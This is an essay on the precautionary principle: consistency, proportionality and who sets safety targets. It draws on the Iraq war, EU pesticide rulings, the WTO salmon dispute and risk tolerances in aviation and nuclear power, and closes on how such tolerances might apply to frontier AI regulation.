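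The table also leaves out how bad each catastrophe would be. Suppose a disease could kill a billion people and a hurried vaccine could kill a million, by equally plausible mechanisms. If the safety target is to avoid any policy that might kill a million people, the vaccine fails, although most people would surely want it. Officials could permit the vaccine by raising the threshold to ten million deaths, but Steel has them choose the target first, and a target they adjust to allow a favoured remedy does little to constrain them. Attempts to build the priority of avoiding catastrophe into formal decision theory also face problems, as Stefánsson (2024) argues in *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle*.

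### Preventive war

In 2003 the United States and Britain invaded Iraq, largely on the ground that its government might have weapons of mass destruction. David Runciman, writing in the London Review of Books (2004), pointed out that Tony Blair's defence of the war could be framed as a precautionary argument. On this argument, when a risk is uncertain and potentially catastrophic, it is better to err on the side of caution, and those who play down the risk should bear the burden of proof. Blair therefore did not need to show that Iraq had the weapons or would give them to terrorists, only that this was possible.

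The precautionary argument for pre-emptive war has the same form as an argument for cutting emissions, so it is a problem for anyone who defends precaution on environmental grounds. Steel applies the principle to pre-emptive war, as Boyer notes, and the consistency requirement gives a reason to treat the two cases differently. An invasion can also lead to a catastrophe by a plausible mechanism. It can kill large numbers of civilians or start a civil war, and a government that has terrible weapons has the most reason to use them when it is about to fall. A version of the principle that recommends war because Iraq might cause a catastrophe will therefore also recommend against war, since the invasion might cause one too.

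Demanding better evidence does not help the case for war. Many earlier wars had killed huge numbers of people and lasted much longer than their planners expected. The evidence that Iraq would cause a comparable disaster was much weaker, and after the invasion the occupying forces found no stockpiles of the weapons. As in the last column of the table, the evidence for the side effect is better than the evidence for the threat, so no standard of evidence can justify the remedy.

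Continuing the United Nations inspections would have been a milder precaution than invading Iraq. Inspectors had returned in November 2002 and worked there until shortly before the invasion. More inspections would have required few resources compared with a war and carried no similar risk of catastrophe. They might have failed, but nobody could be sure that a war would keep weapons away from terrorists either.

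The economist John Quiggin argues in *Incompleteness and the precautionary principle* (2004) that the case for caution is strong, though a supporter of the war might reply that nobody knew what would happen without the invasion either. He argues that the two choices only appear equally uncertain. His argument for a rule against preventive war starts from people's imperfect knowledge and their tendency to overestimate their own capabilities. That tendency would distort a government's forecast of its own invasion more than its forecast of continued inspections, because the invasion depends far more on how well the government carries out its plans.

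A better reply would be to change the harm condition. Suppose the aim is to stop terrorists from ever exploding a nuclear weapon in a city. The supporter could say that even a bad conventional war would be less harmful than such an explosion, so none of its side effects would meet the harm condition. The war would then pass the consistency test if there was enough evidence for the threat. So whether the test rules out the invasion depends partly on what counts as a catastrophe.

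### What counts as a catastrophe?

Manson objects that Steel never says what counts as a catastrophe. Steel describes the effects of climate change as catastrophic and the effects of a carbon tax as not catastrophic, and most people would agree about both. But Manson asks what makes something a health catastrophe or an economic one, and how anyone is to compare the two. He has the same complaint about irreversible damage, which Steel seems to treat as damage that takes a long time to recover from, without saying how long.

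Steel can reply that "catastrophe" is only a placeholder. His procedure starts with a safety target, which officials can state as precisely as they like. Because Steel leaves the harm condition flexible, they could replace "catastrophe" with "more than a million deaths", and Manson's complaint about vagueness would no longer apply.

But a more precise target can make the consistency test too easy to pass. Suppose officials aim to keep global warming below two degrees, and so define the harm condition as warming above two degrees. A carbon tax passes because it does not cause warming. An overnight ban on fossil fuels also passes, even if it starves many millions of people, because the harm condition does not cover starvation. With a target this narrow, officials would again ignore every danger except the one they started with, which was the problem with Sandin's repair.

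The harm condition therefore works only if it covers every kind of serious harm the remedy might cause. That makes Manson's question about comparing catastrophes harder to avoid. Officials need a common measure of deaths, poverty and damage to nature, or at least a judgement about which losses are equally bad. The philosopher Lauren Hartzell-Nichols, whom Rechnitzer quotes, doubts that a single principle can cover such different aims. Protecting the environment for its own sake sometimes requires different actions from protecting human health, so a principle that requires both will sometimes be impossible to follow. She would rather have several precautionary principles, each for a narrow range of threats, and weigh them against each other when they conflict. Officials would still have to compare the harms, but at a later stage.

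Steel's reason for calling climate change catastrophic suggests that officials can measure harm to people by how many would suffer severely, and they can apply the same measure to the remedy. This makes the climate case less straightforward, because a loss of 3.5% of world output is an average. It might mean slightly lower incomes for everyone, which is clearly not a catastrophe, or higher fuel and food prices that push tens of millions of poor people into hunger, which could be one. A government could prevent that hunger by returning the tax revenue to poor households, and on this reading internal consistency might require it to do so.

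Even with a common measure, some cases will be borderline. This is not a serious problem for the climate example if the tax is well designed, since the harms on the two sides are far apart. It matters more for Iraq, where a supporter of the war has to set the threshold of harm above what a bad war might do but below what terrorists might do. Without an independent reason for setting it there, the choice looks like a way of getting the desired answer.

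### Who sets the price?

Munthe raises a related objection, that Steel's two requirements apply to precautions and not to versions of the principle. If a version forbids every option, no precaution can meet those requirements, but this does not show that the version is wrong. Munthe compares it to a rule against needlessly torturing unicorns, which may be valid even though nobody will ever need to apply it. He therefore rejects Steel's claim that internal consistency eliminates such versions. His own theory has a separate requirement that a plausible version must not systematically ban all the options.

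Munthe is right about the definition of consistency, but under Steel's procedure, an official who finds that a version of the principle gives no consistent recommendation is supposed to adjust it by raising the knowledge condition. In practice, this means that a version that bans everything gets replaced. This does not prove that the version was false, but officials looking for a policy don't need that proof.

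The more important part of Munthe's objection concerns what he calls the price of precaution, meaning how much people should give up to be safer. There are countless ways to set the harm and knowledge conditions, and many of them lead to precautions that satisfy both of Steel's requirements but differ enormously in how much people must give up. Munthe concludes that Steel needs an ethical theory to choose between them.

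The selection procedure partly answers this. Once officials have a safety target and a list of possible remedies, the procedure limits which knowledge conditions they can choose, but they can still choose the target. In the example of arsenic in drinking water, one official might want a limit of 10 parts per billion and another a limit of 5. Each can find the cheapest filter that meets their target, and each policy may be internally consistent, as long as the cost doesn't drive people to worse water. The stricter limit may be far more expensive, but efficiency gives no reason to reject it, because a filter that only gets the level down to 10 doesn't meet the target of 5.

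Steel leaves such value judgements to public deliberation, which Hartzell-Nichols considers a major weakness. Rechnitzer suggests Steel would probably answer that the question lies outside the principle. Cost-benefit analysis does not define "benefit" either, and people still find it useful.

The comparison is only partly convincing. Cost-benefit analysts also rely on values that come from elsewhere, but they have a method for measuring them, and they list benefits alongside costs, so anyone can see when a small improvement is very expensive. Steel's procedure sets the target before anyone has compared the costs of different remedies. A high cost can then rule out a precaution only if there is a less costly way to meet the target or if the cost would itself be a catastrophe. A sensible public debate about the target would include rough estimates of what each option would cost, and the meta-rule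 allows this as long as the decision does not wait for good estimates.

The costs can also add up. Suppose there are thirty speculative catastrophes, and a precaution against each costs 1% of world output and has no other serious side effect. Each precaution passes the consistency test by itself, but together they would take more than a quarter of world output, which might well be a catastrophe. Boyer's worry that precaution could become overwhelming is especially pressing here, because there is no obvious limit to the number of disasters people can imagine.

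Steel could best answer by applying the test to all precautions taken together. If acting on every speculative threat would be ruinous, a version that accepts speculation is inconsistent, and officials have to raise the knowledge condition until acting on all the threats that meet it would no longer be ruinous. This would limit the burden of precaution without an ethical theory. But the limit is very high, since it allows any total burden short of a catastrophe, and most people would want to stop well before that.

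## What must a response be proportionate to?

A precaution can meet both of Steel's requirements, internal consistency and efficiency, and still have drawbacks that far outweigh its benefits. Lawyers and philosophers other than Steel define proportionality differently, and they disagree about what a response should be proportionate to. It might be a chosen level of safety, the size of the threat, the strength of the evidence, or the consequences of being wrong.

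A dispute about pesticides and bees is a useful test of these definitions. Neonicotinoids are insecticides that farmers often apply as a coating on seeds. The plant takes up the insecticide as it grows, and some can reach the pollen and nectar. In 2012, after losses of bee colonies, the European Commission ordered a review of three neonicotinoids. The next year it banned their use on around 100 crops, including maize, rapeseed and sunflowers, except in greenhouses and for spraying after flowering. The manufacturers Bayer and Syngenta sued and lost, as the General Court of the European Union reported in *The General Court confirms the validity of the restrictions* (2018).

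Both sides accepted that a colony is in danger if enough individual bees die, but nobody knew how many deaths that takes. According to the judgment (available on BAILII), the Commission relied on its scientific advisers and would not call losses above 3.5% negligible. Bayer cited a 7% limit in draft guidance, and Syngenta cited a study by its own employees that put the figure above 20%.

### The chosen level of protection

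In its 2000 Communication, the European Commission says measures should be proportional to the "chosen level of protection" and must not aim at zero risk. An official therefore starts with a target and looks for ways to reach it, including milder ones such as reduced exposure, tighter controls, provisional limits or a safer substitute. A total ban may be excessive in some cases but the only possible response in others. For example, the court thought the Commission had no alternative to banning the sale of treated seeds, because seeds treated before the restrictions could otherwise have circulated between countries.

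This clause is very close to Steel's efficiency, and it has the same gap. Suppose a ban on nearly all outdoor uses would keep bee losses below 3.5% and cost farmers €500 million a year, while a narrower rule would keep them below 7% and cost €50 million (the money figures are invented). Suppose also that the extra bees the ban would save are worth a total of €100 million a year to everyone who benefits from them. If the target is 3.5%, the ban is the cheapest way to reach it and counts as proportionate, even though society pays an extra €450 million a year for a benefit worth €100 million.

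The Communication deals with this problem in a separate clause. Officials must compare the likely consequences of acting and not acting, in the short and long term, and the measure must produce "an overall advantage". The comparison should include an economic cost-benefit analysis where appropriate and possible, but also consider whether the measure will be effective and whether the public will accept it. Health counts for more than money, though the Commission does not say how much more. The €500 million ban would be hard to defend under this clause.

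The clause has some legal force. In August 2013 the Commission also restricted fipronil, an insecticide made by BASF, without first comparing the consequences of action and inaction. The General Court of the European Union annulled most of those restrictions and held that the Commission had breached the precautionary principle by skipping this step. But the comparison can be rough. The judges rejected a similar complaint about the neonicotinoids, partly because the Commission could not have worked out which farmers across the Union had alternatives.

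In *The precautionary principle and its normative challenges*, René von Schomberg (2006) goes further and treats cost-benefit analysis as part of proportionality. He relies on a ruling about antibiotics in animal feed and concludes that regulators need not always choose the least onerous measure. This seems right. If the target were 7%, the efficient choice would be the €50 million rule, even if a €60 million rule would bring losses down to 4%. Most people who valued the bees at all would pay the extra €10 million.

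### What the courts check

Under European Union law, a measure must be appropriate and necessary for a legitimate aim. If several measures would work, the authorities must use the least onerous. The measure's disadvantages must also not be disproportionate to the aim. This last requirement would rule out the €500 million ban, at least in principle.

In practice, judges apply the test lightly. In agricultural cases, they overturn a measure only if it is "manifestly inappropriate" for its objective, because the law gives the political institutions wide discretion in that area.

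The light review also affected how the court handled side effects. Bayer and Syngenta argued that farmers would switch to older pesticides, used in higher doses and often sprayed, which might be worse for bees. The judges agreed that the Commission had to expect some switching, but the companies' study was mainly about economic losses and had not examined the substitutes' effects on bees. Germany, France, Italy and Slovenia had suspended some uses of neonicotinoids for several years and had not reported any environmental damage. The court allowed the Commission to take their silence as a sign that there was none, or very little.

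That is weak evidence, since a government that does not look for harm has nothing to report. The Commission would hardly have accepted the same lack of reports as evidence that neonicotinoids were safe, and this double standard would fail Steel's consistency test.

An older case, *Artegodan*, shows how the balance changes when there are health benefits on both sides. The Commission had ordered the withdrawal of several long-established anti-obesity drugs. In 2002 the Court of First Instance annulled the decisions, mainly because the Commission lacked the power to make them, but the court added that they would have been unlawful anyway. In 1996 the Commission's scientific committee had accepted an average weight loss of two to five kilograms as evidence that the drugs worked. Three years later the committee decided from the same data that only long-term weight loss counted. The court held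 that a new medical consensus could not justify a withdrawal unless new data supported it.

In the full judgment, also on BAILII, the court defines the precautionary principle as giving health, safety and the environment precedence over economic interests, and says that the choice of a level of protection must itself be proportionate. Both statements can hold only if "precedence" means extra weight rather than absolute priority, since an absolute priority would leave nothing to balance. Precedence also helps little with medicines, because how much harm a regulator can accept from a drug depends on how much good the drug does. The manufacturers complained that patients would be left with only orlistat and sibutramine as alternatives. The committee had assessed each of the old drugs alone, without comparing it with these. Sibutramine was itself under safety review by March 2002, and regulators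 suspended it in 2010.

### Evidence, threat and remedy

The bioethicist David Resnik argues in *Precautionary Reasoning in Environmental and Public Health Policy* (2021) for taking reasonable measures against plausible and serious threats. Whether a measure is reasonable depends partly on its balance of benefits and costs, its fairness, its consistency with other decisions, and whether the people deciding have used the evidence responsibly. Resnik would therefore have a direct reason to reject the €500 million ban. He would also want to know who pays, which a total may not show. A ban that is worthwhile overall may still ruin a few thousand rapeseed growers, and compensating them might make it reasonable. Resnik offers no formula for combining these considerations, so reasonable people could still disagree about the same ban.

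The economist Alan Randall analyses precautionary principles in *Risk and Precaution* (2011) as rules that connect the evidence, the threat and the remedy, which he thinks should match. Weak evidence of a moderate threat might justify a warning label, while a drastic remedy needs strong evidence, a terrible threat or both. Steel's official demands better evidence only when the remedy could itself be catastrophic, whereas Randall's would also demand it for remedies that are far less harmful.

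Randall also points out that remedies that produce knowledge need less evidence to justify them. Suppose officials allowed neonicotinoids only in a few regions and paid scientists to monitor the bees there and elsewhere. If the fears were unfounded, the monitoring would probably show it, and the restriction could end after a few years. A complete ban costs more and produces less knowledge, because scientists cannot observe a pesticide's effects in fields where nobody uses it. A trial like this is acceptable only if any harm stays local and people can stop it, so it would be a bad way to learn about an organism that spreads by itself.

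The philosopher Jonathan Birch proposes four tests in *The Edge of Sentience* (2024), a book about how to treat beings that may be able to feel. A response should be permissible in principle, adequate, reasonably necessary and consistent. The first test excludes responses that violate a community's basic commitments, however well they would work. An adequate response reduces the risk to an acceptable level, and a reasonably necessary one does no more than it must to achieve that. Consistency requires people to consider how they respond to other risks.

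If 3.5% is the acceptable level, the €500 million ban is adequate, and it seems necessary too, since no cheaper measure would be adequate. The tests alone therefore do not clearly exclude the ban. But Birch wants panels of ordinary citizens, informed by experts, to apply the tests, and a panel that had seen the costs might well decide that 7% was acceptable. So the people who apply the tests do much of the weighing of costs.

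### Review and the duty to find out

A precaution against a false alarm does less damage if it ends quickly. The European Commission therefore makes precautionary measures subject to review, but their duration depends on scientific progress rather than a fixed deadline. They stay in force as long as the evidence is inconclusive and the risk seems too high for society to bear. Similarly, a trade agreement on food safety and animal and plant health lets a country adopt a provisional measure when the scientific evidence is insufficient, but the country must base the measure on the information available, look for more, and review the measure within a reasonable time. The Commission adds that governments should not use tight budgets or political priorities to excuse excessive delays.

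A measure that lasts until the evidence improves will last forever if nobody collects any, so someone has to be responsible for the research. For medicines, pesticides and food additives, European law makes the companies responsible, and they cannot sell a product until they have shown that it is safe enough. For most other products, consumers and their associations have to demonstrate the danger, according to EUR-Lex's *The precautionary principle*, an official summary of the Communication. The authorities can shift that burden to the producer when they take a precautionary measure, but only case by case.

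The burden of proof can also shift during a product's life. Bayer had to prove that its pesticides met the conditions for approval, but after approval the Commission had to show that they no longer did. The standard was fairly low, since solid evidence that raised reasonable doubts was enough, even if it left the scientific question open. This gives companies a strong incentive to do research before approval and a much weaker one afterwards, when new findings can mainly hurt them. After a restriction the incentive returns, because good data may get the product back on the market.

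### The innovation principle

Since 2013 the European Regulation and Innovation Forum, an industry group, has promoted an "innovation principle" as a complement to precaution. Under this principle, European institutions should fully assess and address the effect on innovation of any policy or regulation they consider. Critics suspect companies of trying to neutralise the precautionary principle. The European Commission has nevertheless adopted a version for its impact assessments.

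Under a mild reading, the principle adds little to a proper comparison of costs and benefits. An official considering the neonicotinoid ban should count the safer pesticides that companies might no longer develop, as well as the harm to bees. But if "address" means preventing every loss of innovation, the principle becomes the reverse of strong precaution, protecting innovation whatever the harm. Daniel Castro and Michael McLaughlin of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, come close to this in a 2019 report on AI, where they argue that speculative concerns should not hold back concrete benefits. That is fair for a product that already works, but the benefits of a model nobody has built are also speculative, and it would be arbitrary to exclude only the speculative harms.

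The better argument for counting lost innovation is that a new technology can itself be a precaution. The OECD's *Understanding and Applying the Precautionary Principle in the Energy Transition* cites figures showing that 409 nuclear reactors opened in the 32 years before the Chernobyl accident and 194 in the three decades after it. It raises the question of whether, given climate change, precaution still favours avoiding nuclear power or now favours using it. Where a new energy technology can credibly help, it recommends ordinary regulation or, if the possible harm justifies it, restrictions with strict monitoring and gradual introduction. This approach gives innovation no special status, since a new technology gets credit only if it reduces a danger.

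The legal precedence of health over economic interests can also weigh against a restriction that slows innovation. If the restriction delays a medicine, it harms patients' health as well as companies' profits, so it would be wrong to count the whole loss as economic.

### The costs of being wrong

The economist Kim Kaivanto proposed a model in 2025 that covers both precaution and innovation in AI. It uses signal detection theory, which was developed for problems such as telling a faint radar echo from noise. A regulator can make two kinds of mistake: restricting something harmless or permitting something harmful. The best policy depends on how bad each mistake would be, how likely the harm is, and how well the available science can distinguish the harmful from the harmless.

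Suppose scientists test a chemical and get a result. Let L be the number of times more likely that result would be if the chemical were harmful than if it were harmless. With p as the probability of harm before the test, the regulator should restrict the chemical if

L > ((1 − p) / p) × (cost of wrongly restricting / cost of wrongly permitting).

If the chance of harm is one in five, the first fraction is 4. If wrongly permitting the chemical is four times as bad as wrongly restricting it, the threshold is 1, and the regulator should restrict it whenever the result is more likely for a harmful chemical than for a harmless one. If wrongly permitting it is 400 times as bad, the threshold falls to 0.01, and the regulator should restrict it unless the result is at least a hundred times as likely for a harmless chemical as for a harmful one.

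In that second case, whether to wait for the test depends on how good it is. In a simple example, results follow a bell curve, with a higher average for harmful chemicals. If the two averages are only one standard deviation apart, a harmless chemical has about a 1 in 50,000 chance of a result good enough to clear it, so the regulator should restrict the chemical immediately rather than wait. If the averages are four standard deviations apart, the test would clear a harmless chemical about 80% of the time and a harmful one less than once in a thousand, so a quick test would be well worth having.

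Kaivanto equates a weak precautionary principle like Rio's with the decision to restrict an activity without waiting. A weak innovation principle corresponds to the opposite case, where wrongly restricting the activity would cause such large losses that the regulator should permit it without waiting. In cases between these two, the regulator should wait and monitor. The two principles do not conflict, because they apply to different combinations of potential losses and evidence.

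The model also accounts for side effects. If farmers replace neonicotinoids with something worse for bees, a mistaken restriction on neonicotinoids does more harm and a justified one does less good, so the case for restricting them is weaker. Once a measure has passed this test, the regulator must still compare it with the alternatives and choose the one with the greatest net benefit, which would favour the €50 million rule over the €500 million ban.

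One difficulty is agreeing on the costs. When the evidence is barely enough to distinguish harmful from harmless, a slight disagreement about expected costs can lead one person to immediate restriction and another to immediate permission. Some people also refuse to assign any finite cost to certain losses, such as the extinction of a species, and the model cannot represent their view.

Kaivanto's model supports regulatory sandboxes, in which a company tries out a product on a small scale and for a limited time under a regulator's supervision, so that mistakes do little harm while everyone learns. Kaivanto concludes that this argument does not extend to the most capable AI models. These general-purpose models have an open-ended range of uses, so nobody can list the possible mistakes, let alone estimate how much harm they would do. The same difficulty would affect any attempt to use the formula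 to decide on a pause or a scaling limit.

### Who should set the target?

The definitions give different verdicts on the €500 million ban when the target is losses below 3.5%:

| Account of proportionality | Does it reject the ban? |
|---|---|
| Steel's efficiency | No |
| European Commission's proportionality clause | No |
| Commission's comparison of costs and benefits | Probably, unless it gives bees a very large extra weight |
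| EU courts | In principle, but rarely in practice |
| Resnik | Yes, if the costs outweigh everything else |
| Randall | Only if the threat or the evidence is too weak |
| Birch | Only if the panel changes the target or finds the extra protection unnecessary |
| Kaivanto | Yes |

If the test does not weigh a target's disadvantages against its value, whoever sets the target must. The European Commission calls deciding how much risk is acceptable an "eminently political" responsibility. The General Court agrees that the political institutions must decide how probable and how severe an effect has to be before it is unacceptable. Alessandra Donati (2021), in *The Precautionary Principle under European Union Law*, argues that the principle binds these institutions mainly in their procedure, so they must take it into account but remain free to decide whether to adopt a precautionary measure.

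This freedom is more worrying because the targets are unclear. Von Schomberg observes that governments hardly ever state them in numbers. The European treaties require a "high" level of protection, which need not be the highest technically possible. Sometimes people disagree about whether an effect is harmful at all. When critics warned that genes from modified crops could spread into the environment, some scientists asked why that would matter.

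A vague target makes it easy to call almost any measure proportionate, because an official can interpret the target afterwards to suit the measure. The dispute over 3.5%, 7% and 20% shows how scientists can also end up choosing the target as part of their analysis. Biologists can estimate how many deaths endanger a colony, but they have no special authority to decide how much danger is acceptable or what farmers should pay to avoid it.

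An elected body is the best candidate for setting the target, because voters can remove it. Before choosing a measure, it should publish the target and a rough cost for each level of protection it considered. Companies and campaigners will lobby it. A citizens' panel of the kind Birch recommends is harder to lobby and could advise the elected body, though the panel's members would depend heavily on whoever briefed them.

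Von Schomberg notes that international law lets each country choose its own level of protection. This works reasonably well for pesticide residues in food, since a country that tolerates more of them mainly endangers its own people, but it works badly for dangers that cross borders. If one government accepts a higher risk of an epidemic in return for faster progress in biology, its neighbours bear much of that risk without having had any say in the level of protection.

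## When must comparable hazards be treated alike?

A country that is free to choose its own level of protection can still choose inconsistently, accepting almost no risk from one hazard and a great deal from another that is just as dangerous. Consistency across hazards rules this out, because it is a legal requirement to take comparable measures against comparable hazards. Steel's internal consistency permits it, because it requires checking a measure only against its own justification.

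Australia's old rules on imported fish were internally consistent but treated similar hazards very differently. In 1975 Australia banned fresh, chilled and frozen salmon from Canada to keep foreign diseases away from its own fish, and Canada later challenged the ban at the World Trade Organization (WTO). The ban did not itself spread fish diseases, the danger it was meant to prevent. But Australia let in other fish that could carry some of the same diseases. A ban on every risky source of electricity would have the opposite problem, because it would treat the hazards alike but create dangers of its own.

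### The Commission's benchmark

The European Commission's consistency clause also applies when missing data make it impossible to characterise a risk. Measures should then be comparable in nature and scope with those already taken "in equivalent areas in which all the scientific data are available". A separate clause on non-discrimination forbids officials to treat comparable situations differently, or different situations in the same way, without objective grounds.

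Suppose a regulator limits a well-studied pesticide so that it makes no more than one consumer in a million ill. A new pesticide seems to work in a similar way, but the few studies of it disagree. Consistency suggests the same target for both, but the Commission's clause doesn't help the regulator decide which study of the new pesticide to believe.

In *Implementing the Precautionary Principle*, the legal scholar Geistfeld (2001) proposes that regulators adopt the risk estimate that potential victims would reasonably prefer, then follow the usual procedure for known hazards. In his example, scientists can defend three estimates of a risk: substantial, very low and none. Most of the evidence favours "very low", but potential victims would prefer the regulator to assume the risk is substantial, so that uncertainty cannot work against them. The regulator then compares the cost of a precaution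 with the smallest payment that people would accept for facing a risk of that size.

An advantage of this proposal is that it puts all the extra caution into the estimate, so a life counts the same whether the hazard is old or new. It works less well when a restriction would also endanger people. Patients who would go without a banned medicine are potential victims too, and they would prefer the regulator to assume the ban is very dangerous. Geistfeld's rule does not specify whose preferred estimate the regulator should use.

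### Australia's salmon

Lawyers developed the most detailed test of consistency to apply Article 5.5 of the WTO's 1994 agreement on food safety and animal and plant health. The article, reprinted in the WTO's *Major Decisions and Documents* (2018), requires each country to avoid "arbitrary or unjustifiable distinctions" between the levels of protection it considers appropriate in different situations. But a country breaches the article only if those distinctions also result in discrimination or a disguised restriction on international trade, so the article does not prohibit inconsistent treatment of hazards that aren't traded.

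A WTO panel took up Canada's complaint about the salmon ban in 1997 and ruled against Australia in June 1998. That October, the WTO Appellate Body upheld the panel's finding under Article 5.5.

The panel compared salmon with other fish that Australia let in: uncooked herring, cod, haddock, eel and others for food; whole frozen herring for bait; and live ornamental fish. Australia argued that situations were comparable only if they involved both similar diseases and similar consequences. The Appellate Body held that either similarity was enough, and that the products needed to share only one disease of concern.

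The panel then considered whether Australia had a good reason for the difference. Australia aimed to reduce the risk from salmon to "very low levels", yet it admitted bait and ornamental fish that, on the evidence, seemed to carry at least as high a risk. This is unsurprising, because anglers throw bait into the water, whereas most imported salmon goes to kitchens. The panel therefore found the difference in treatment arbitrary or unjustifiable.

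Australia also wanted to count diseases that nobody had yet detected in Pacific salmon. The Appellate Body replied that doing so would mean counting every undetected disease of herring and ornamental fish too, which would be highly speculative and probably wouldn't change the result. Steel's procedure likewise applies the same standard of evidence to a threat and its remedy.

Finally, the panel had to decide whether the ban was a disguised restriction on trade. It considered the arbitrary difference in treatment, the large gap between a ban and free entry, and the lack of a proper risk assessment. It also noted that a draft report in 1995 had recommended admitting salmon under certain conditions, but the final report in 1996 recommended keeping the ban without explaining the change. The panel suspected pressure from the Australian salmon industry. The panel also counted discrimination between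 fish products as a separate factor, but the Appellate Body rejected this because it only repeated the point about arbitrary differences.

The judges required little similarity before comparing two hazards, and then asked for a reason for treating them differently. That order seems sensible for other hazards too. If a comparison first required proof that two hazards were alike in every important way, officials could always find some difference and avoid it.

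### Which differences matter?

The WTO committee responsible for the agreement adopted guidelines on Article 5.5 in 2000. They give some idea of what governments consider relevant, though they are not a legal interpretation. Under the guidelines, a country should compare the likelihood and consequences of two risks before calling them similar, in common units if it can. In exceptional cases, it may accept a lower level of protection for risks that people take voluntarily. The negotiators' examples included alcohol, smoked fish and fish species known to be toxic.

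Geistfeld's account of compensation helps explain this exception. A worker who takes a dangerous job usually gets higher wages, but someone living next to a polluting factory may get nothing. The neighbour therefore has a better claim to protection, even if the two risks are equally large. In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr estimated that people accept voluntary risks about a thousand times greater than involuntary ones. On this view, regulators have good reason to be stricter about an AI model that might start an epidemic than about one that gives its own user bad investment advice.

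Two hazards with the same expected harm might also deserve different measures if people can correct a mistake with only one of them. A company can recall a bad batch of tinned fish, but nobody may be able to remove a disease once it is established in wild fish. Similarly, a developer can withdraw a model that runs only on its own computers, but cannot recall every copy of a model that people have downloaded.

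It is harder to say whether the quality of the evidence should matter. Officials break the meta-rule if they are more lenient towards a hazard simply because they know less about it, but if they are stricter for that reason, they may count the same doubt twice. It seems better to keep the same target for both hazards and review the measures for the less certain one sooner.

Differences in the cost of control are the hardest case, because whether they justify different treatment depends on what officials are trying to make equal. Suppose two chemicals each kill 100 people a year, and filters could cut each total to 10. The filters for one chemical cost €9 million a year, or €100,000 per life saved, and those for the other cost €9 billion, or €100 million per life saved. If equal treatment means equal remaining risk, the government should buy both sets of filters. If it means spending up to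 the same amount to save a life, the government should probably buy only the cheaper set, and the other chemical would still kill 100 people a year.

Article 5.5 compares levels of protection, which favours equal remaining risk, while Geistfeld compares costs with the value of safety, which favours equal spending. Equal spending saves more lives for the same money, and it is hard to object to when everyone faces both chemicals. But if the chemical that is more expensive to control threatens only one town, its residents could fairly complain that they each face a far greater remaining risk than people elsewhere.

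### Reactors, airliners and dangerous germs

People who want AI regulated like other dangerous technologies usually have nuclear power or aviation in mind. Officials in both fields state how much risk they will tolerate.

| Regulator | Event | Tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| US Federal Aviation Administration | A failure that could destroy an airliner | About 1 in a billion per flight-hour, for each type of failure |
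| US Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Severe damage to a reactor's core | 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year, as a guideline |
| UK Office for Nuclear Regulation | Accidents at a site that kill at least 100 people | 1 in 100,000 per year as the basic level, 1 in 10 million as the objective |
| US health agencies | Escape of a dangerous pathogen from a laboratory | No figure |

The aviation figure came from the accident record. Serious accidents were happening about once in a million flight-hours, and failures in the aircraft's systems caused roughly a tenth of them. Officials wanted new designs to do no worse, so they allowed one such accident in ten million flight-hours. They assumed that an airliner had about a hundred potentially catastrophic types of failure and divided the allowance equally between them, which gave each type a limit of one in a billion flight-hours.

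The American nuclear regulator based its 1986 safety goals on a comparison with other hazards. A reactor should add no more than 0.1% to a nearby resident's risk of being killed promptly in an accident. British officials also consider cost. When a risk lies between the basic level and the objective, the operator must reduce it as far as is reasonably practicable, which means until the sacrifice needed to reduce it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

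Controls on pathogen research specify precautions without estimating the probability of an escape. American laboratories follow guidelines that define four biosafety levels, and the right level depends on how easily the pathogen spreads, how ill it makes people, whether there is a treatment, and what the scientists plan to do with it. At the highest level, staff wear suits with their own air supply or work through sealed cabinets. Laboratories must also register before they handle certain listed pathogens, and staff with access to them must pass a security check.

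The rules of AI companies are more like those for pathogens. In 2023 Anthropic loosely modelled its AI safety levels on biosafety levels. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, observe that the safety practices emerging for frontier AI often fit poorly with established risk management, in which an organisation first sets criteria for how much risk is acceptable. AI companies tend to set capability thresholds instead. A company might decide, for example, to add safeguards once a model could enable a non-expert to make and use a biological weapon. This threshold specifies when the company will act, but not how much risk may remain afterwards.

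*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores one company's framework 7% for setting a risk tolerance, because the framework only implies one. It recommends that the company state the maximum risk it will accept in each area, ideally as a probability and a severity. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) proposes taking this decision away from companies. The public would deliberate on acceptable failure rates for high-risk uses of AI, and international standards bodies would turn the results into technical standards. According to the paper, no major jurisdiction has yet set such rates.

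*Bounding the Black Box* has the better argument about who should decide, since a company that sets its own tolerance has an obvious interest in a lenient one. But borrowing numbers from other industries requires care. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reviews precedents from aviation, medicine, nuclear power and chemicals and finds no single method that suits them all. American regulators of medical devices, for instance, consider how likely a device is to malfunction, how likely a malfunction is to harm the patient, and how many patients will use the device, but an AI model with open-ended uses has no obvious equivalent of a malfunction.

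### How far outside the tolerance is AI?

The computer scientist Stuart Russell has tried to derive a risk tolerance for AI directly from the one for nuclear power. In the article *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (2025), he takes one in ten million per year as the acceptable chance of a nuclear meltdown. Extinction would be far worse, so he puts its acceptable chance between one in 100 million and one in a billion. He concludes that AI systems are 100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow.

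This implies that AI now carries an extinction risk of about one in a thousand per year. The article also reports estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe from the heads of AI companies, including 10% from Sundar Pichai of Google and 25% from Dario Amodei of Anthropic. These are not annual figures, but a 10% risk spread over 25 years would still be about four in a thousand per year.

Russell's starting point is a thousand times stricter than the American guideline for core damage. If he had started from that guideline, AI would be only 100 to 1,000 times too dangerous. But he allows extinction to be just 10 to 100 times less likely than a meltdown, although it would kill far more people than any reactor accident. His conclusion therefore depends much more on the estimate of the risk from AI than on the exact tolerance. That estimate comes from expert opinion, not from any tested model.

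### The missing statistics

Critics of such proposals object that AI has no record of failures that a developer could use to show that its system meets a tolerance. *Bounding the Black Box* accepts that no such record exists for uses like emergency response and medical triage, and that regulators therefore cannot derive a tolerance from past accidents as they did in aviation.

This problem is temporary for common failures. To show with 95% confidence that a system makes a dangerous mistake in fewer than one in 100,000 cases, testers need about 300,000 cases without one, and a widely used system could handle that many in days. The objection is much stronger for rare catastrophes. Confirming a rate below one failure per billion hours by the same method would take about three billion hours, or 340,000 years, without a failure.

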